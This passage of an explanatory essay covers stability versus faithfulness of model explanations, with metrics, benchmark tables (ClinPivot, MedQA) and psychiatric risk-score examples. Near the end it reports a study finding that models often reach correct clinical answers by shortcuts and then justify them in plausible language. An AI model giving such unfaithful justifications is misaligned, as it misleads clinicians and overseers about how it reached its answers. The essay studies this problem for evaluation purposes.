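A stability test with fifty irrelevant details gives direct evidence about the contract "details like these will not change the score", but only indirect evidence about the contract "the score is accurate". Jacovi and colleagues mention a user who expects a model not to base decisions on the number of commas in a text. If the model breaks that expectation, the user has reason to doubt its accuracy, but a model that ignores commas can still be wrong for other reasons.

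People can be justified in trusting an unstable model if they know when it is unstable. Suppose irrelevant lines change the score only when the profile has no diagnosis. A doctor who knows this can rely on the scores for profiles that include a diagnosis.

### What the four cases support

If neither the score nor the credits change, the model has probably ignored the chocolate line in this profile, but the credits could still be wrong. Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is one that is the same for every input.

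At least one well-known method, guided backpropagation, comes close to this. It computes credit from gradients but discards the negative ones as it works back through the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers. The method's maps of important pixels looked much the same as before, even though this had erased everything the classifier had learned.

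If the credits change but the score doesn't, the attribution method may be at fault. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared two methods on 180 cases with BERT, measuring how often the most important word changed after the text was edited. It changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out, so the choice of method accounts for some of the change. But the model may also have reached the same score by relying less on the diagnosis and more on sleep, in which case a faithful explanation would have to change.

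Many stability tests don't separate instability in the model from instability in the attribution method. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added slight random noise to an image and found that the classifier mislabelled about half of the altered copies, and 85% with a little more noise. A test that required the same explanation for all of these copies would give the attribution method a worse score because of the classifier's weakness. The researchers propose comparing explanations only between similar inputs that also have nearly the same logit for the predicted label. This removes the clearest cases of model instability, but two inputs can have the same logit for different reasons.

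If the score changes but the credits don't, the explanation has probably left something out. This is strong evidence against a model's stated weights if the change in the score is well above the noise floor. It is weaker evidence against a ranking, because the credits behind a ranking can change without changing the order.

If the score and the explanation both change, the explanation may be entirely faithful, since it has to mention the chocolate line if that line changed the score. Requiring the explanation to stay the same would hide a fault in the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test based on this idea, which Wiegreffe and colleagues call robustness equivalence. They add increasing noise to a model's input and check whether its label and its written explanation become unstable at the same noise levels. A faithful explanation should pass, but an unfaithful one could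 too, because it might change along with the score and wrongly attribute the change to the patient's sleep.

### Measuring stability against faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues measured both properties for several attribution methods. Their *sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation that a tiny change to the input can cause. Their *infidelity* compares the change in output that the credits predict with the actual change. For removing lines from a profile, it is

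infidelity = average of (total credit of the removed lines − actual drop in the score)²

Suppose removing the diagnosis lowers a risk score by 15 points, removing the line about sleep lowers it by 8, and removing the chocolate line lowers it by 1. An explanation that always gives every line zero credit has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but its infidelity is (15² + 8² + 1²)/3 ≈ 97. Leave-one-out credits have an infidelity of zero here because the method and the test both remove one line at a time.

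The table gives results for two sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet). Lower is better in every column. The smoothed methods average the explanation over many noisy copies of the image. The last row is for an explanation designed to minimize infidelity when square patches are removed from the image, and these tests measure infidelity in the same way.

| Method | Sensitivity, digits | Infidelity, digits | Sensitivity, photographs | Infidelity, photographs |
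|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Designed for low infidelity | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing made both methods more stable and slightly more faithful, so there isn't always a trade-off between the two qualities. But stability improved much more than faithfulness. On photographs, smoothing halved the gradient's sensitivity but lowered its infidelity by only 4%. The most faithful method was also the most stable on digits, but it was the least stable on photographs, so anyone choosing a method for photographs by stability would have rejected it.

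An experiment with people also favoured faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it. They then showed 16 people explanations of the classifiers' predictions and asked whether each classifier had used the picture or the caption. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation designed for low infidelity, 53% with integrated gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients and 47% with plain gradients. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure comes from only 32 answers, and the best explanation had an advantage because it was designed to measure the effect of removing the picture or the caption. Still, smoothing the gradients led to only one more correct answer out of 32.

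Other studies find a trade-off between stability and faithfulness, partly because they define faithfulness differently. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) found that heavier smoothing makes explanations more stable when the training data change but less faithful. However, Ye measured faithfulness to the original gradient map, and a smoothed map can differ from a noisy original without being less faithful to the model.

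Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that some popular methods produce smooth maps by, in effect, explaining a simpler substitute for the model. They measure the resulting "explanation gap".

Whether stabilizing an explanation makes it more or less faithful can also depend on the metric, even within a single study. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests a way of stabilizing attributions that slightly lowered faithfulness on the usual metrics but raised it considerably on metrics designed to be robust to noise. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so the size of any trade-off between stability and faithfulness in large language models is still unclear.

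### Sensitivity to what matters

A model should ignore a patient's liking for chocolate but not a new diagnosis of kidney disease. Lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, can be dangerous for people whose kidneys work poorly. A model that recommends lithium whether or not the patient has kidney disease would still do very well on a stability test, because the test adds only irrelevant information.

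*Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) tests models on relevant changes of this kind. Each of the 2,015 questions in its benchmark, ClinPivot, describes a patient and lists possible treatments. The description includes a "pivot", such as another illness, an allergy or a drug interaction, that can rule out the usual treatment. The table compares the models' accuracy on ClinPivot with their scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

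| Model | MedQA | ClinPivot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 96.5% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 95.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.2% | 61.9% |

The average gap is 30 percentage points, but failure to react to the pivot may not explain all of it, because the two tests use different questions and ClinPivot doesn't include versions of its cases without the pivot. Its answer key comes from a database of drug-disease relations, not clinical guidelines, and the database may have missing or outdated links. Cho and colleagues say the benchmark is not a test of clinical safety. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

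A more direct measure is *pivot sensitivity*, which is how often a model avoids the original treatment when the pivot rules it out. Qwen3 8B did so only 41% of the time. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 62%, which is possible only because the pivot does not rule out the original treatment in every question. A model that never changed its answer would still get some questions right, so overall accuracy overstates how well a model responds to the pivot.

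When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on medical facts in the form of ordinary questions, its MedQA score rose from 90.1% to 92.1%, but its pivot sensitivity fell slightly, to 40%. Training it on the same facts in the form of treatment decisions raised pivot sensitivity to 62% and ClinPivot accuracy to 70.9%, above every model in the table. Some of that gain may come from learning the database's conventions, since the training examples resemble the test. This training also made the model worse at following general instructions, though mixing in general training data reversed most of that loss.

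ClinPivot contains only relevant changes, and the psychiatric audit by Panda and colleagues contained only irrelevant ones. A better test would use both.

### Whether unstable explanations predict errors

Instability would be useful if it warned people about wrong answers. An early study by Marjanović and colleagues gave mixed results. They added noise to texts and tested five language models with fewer than a billion parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They first checked whether a model gives worse explanations when it is less certain of its answer, judging explanations by how well they matched the words that human annotators had marked as important. With noisy texts included, the correlation between uncertainty and this match ranged from −0.38 on film reviews to 0.45 on posts labelled for hate speech, so in some datasets less certain answers tended to have better explanations. These correlations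 cover only correct answers, and an explanation that matches people's reasons need not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Unstable explanations were more informative about the models themselves. Replacing letters with digits and symbols made BERT much less accurate but barely raised its uncertainty scores. Most methods' explanations changed more under this kind of noise than when synonyms replaced words, so they reflected the drop in accuracy better than the uncertainty scores did. SmoothGrad, which averages away noise, was fairly stable throughout and didn't show this pattern, so making an explanation more stable can hide a sign that the model is less accurate. This comparison is between kinds of noise, so it doesn't show that an unstable explanation can identify which individual answers are wrong.

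Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, try to predict individual errors. They have a model write several explanations for a question, and then ask it how likely each explanation is to follow logically from the question. The confidence in an answer is its average probability given each explanation, weighted by these ratings. Suppose three explanations have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model gives HIGH a probability of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 after reading them. The ratings add up to 1.8, so the confidence in HIGH is

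(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 1.8 ≈ 0.62

On five sets of questions, this method separated GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's right answers from their wrong ones better on average than four alternatives, including asking the models how confident they were. However, it measures whether plausible explanations lead to the same answer, not whether an explanation stays stable when irrelevant information is added.

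Instability during reasoning is also some evidence that the answer will be wrong. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures how abruptly a model's next-token probabilities change as it writes. For Llama 3.2 1B, a random wrong answer was less stable over the first 50 steps than a random right one about 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. In one setting, however, most wrong answers were stable, and the relationship weakened or even reversed. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it without any sign of instability.

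A correct answer is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares six models on clinical questions and reports an average faithfulness score of 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones. The paper attributes this to models often reaching the right answer by a shortcut and then justifying it in plausible clinical language. It also warns against treating consistency, or agreement between models, as a sign of faithfulness.

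No one seems to have directly tested, in current frontier models, whether an answer is more likely to be wrong when an irrelevant addition shifts the credit its explanation gives to parts of the input. Until someone does, a shift is a good reason to check an answer, but answers without one are still worth checking.

### Models trained alike

An explanation can be stable for one model but differ in another that is just as accurate. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a small language model on the same data, changing only the random seed. Among copies that were equally accurate and gave the same answers, they measured how well each copy's explanation correlated with the average of the others.

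When the copies had to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", their explanations agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", only the absence of "John" identified the second group, and the correlation between explanations for that group fell to about 0.7. The attribution method can give credit only to words in the text, so it could not credit the absence of "John". Psychiatric profiles could have the same problem. A low risk score may depend on the profile *not* mentioning a past suicide attempt, and the method cannot credit that omission to any line in the profile.

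Agreement also differed significantly between two real tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary.

Caraker and colleagues ran a smaller test with five copies of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. They ranked words by the models' attention weights and counted a pair of neighbouring words as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. This standard is strict, because with five copies, one copy that orders the pair differently is enough to exceed the threshold. They found that 14.5% of pairs were unstable. When they imitated retraining by adding random noise to a model's weights, 88% were unstable, so artificial noise can greatly exaggerate instability.

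Each explanation may still correctly describe the copy of the model it was generated for, but a hospital that tests one version of a model has to repeat the test when the developer replaces that version.

### Choosing a standard

Perfect invariance is the simplest standard, but it is too strict for a single run because sampling alone can change a score. It makes more sense for averages over many runs, with a stated margin such as one point. The added details must also be irrelevant to the case, which is hard to establish for personal facts.

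A second option is to require models to be at least as stable as people. This seems fair because irrelevant facts sway people too, as the dilution effect shows. Medical students' recommendations in the MedPerturb study were also far from consistent. But people and models tend to fail on different inputs. Marjanović and colleagues cite experiments in which BERT made errors after changes that readers could easily cope with, and others in which its predictions stayed the same after changes that made a text hard for people to understand. A model could therefore match people's average stability and still fail where no doctor would expect it. Its mistakes would also recur at every hospital that uses it, while the mistakes of many doctors partly cancel out.

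The third option is to limit how bad the worst cases can be. Averages can hide large losses on a few questions, as the worst-tail results showed, and a good average does not help the patients affected. The limit has to apply to a defined set of additions, since no test can cover all irrelevant text.

The limit on the share of irrelevant lines that change a patient's label should be stricter if someone can choose which lines to add. If 5% of irrelevant lines change the label, a single line added by accident has a 5% chance of wrongly changing it. Someone who can try twenty lines has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding one that changes it, if the lines act independently. To keep that person's chance below 5%, at most about 0.26% of lines can change the label. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,170 randomly chosen lines without a single change, compared with 59 for the 5%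 limit.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the right test of an explanation's faithfulness depends partly on what the rules require it to disclose and on the purpose of that disclosure. Its example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down. A rejected applicant and an auditor may need different explanations of the same decision.

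For a psychiatric risk score, a limit on the worst cases is the most useful of the three standards, because one wrong score can seriously harm a patient. The standard should also require the score to change by some minimum amount in response to relevant facts. Otherwise a developer could meet the limit by making the model less responsive to everything in the profile.
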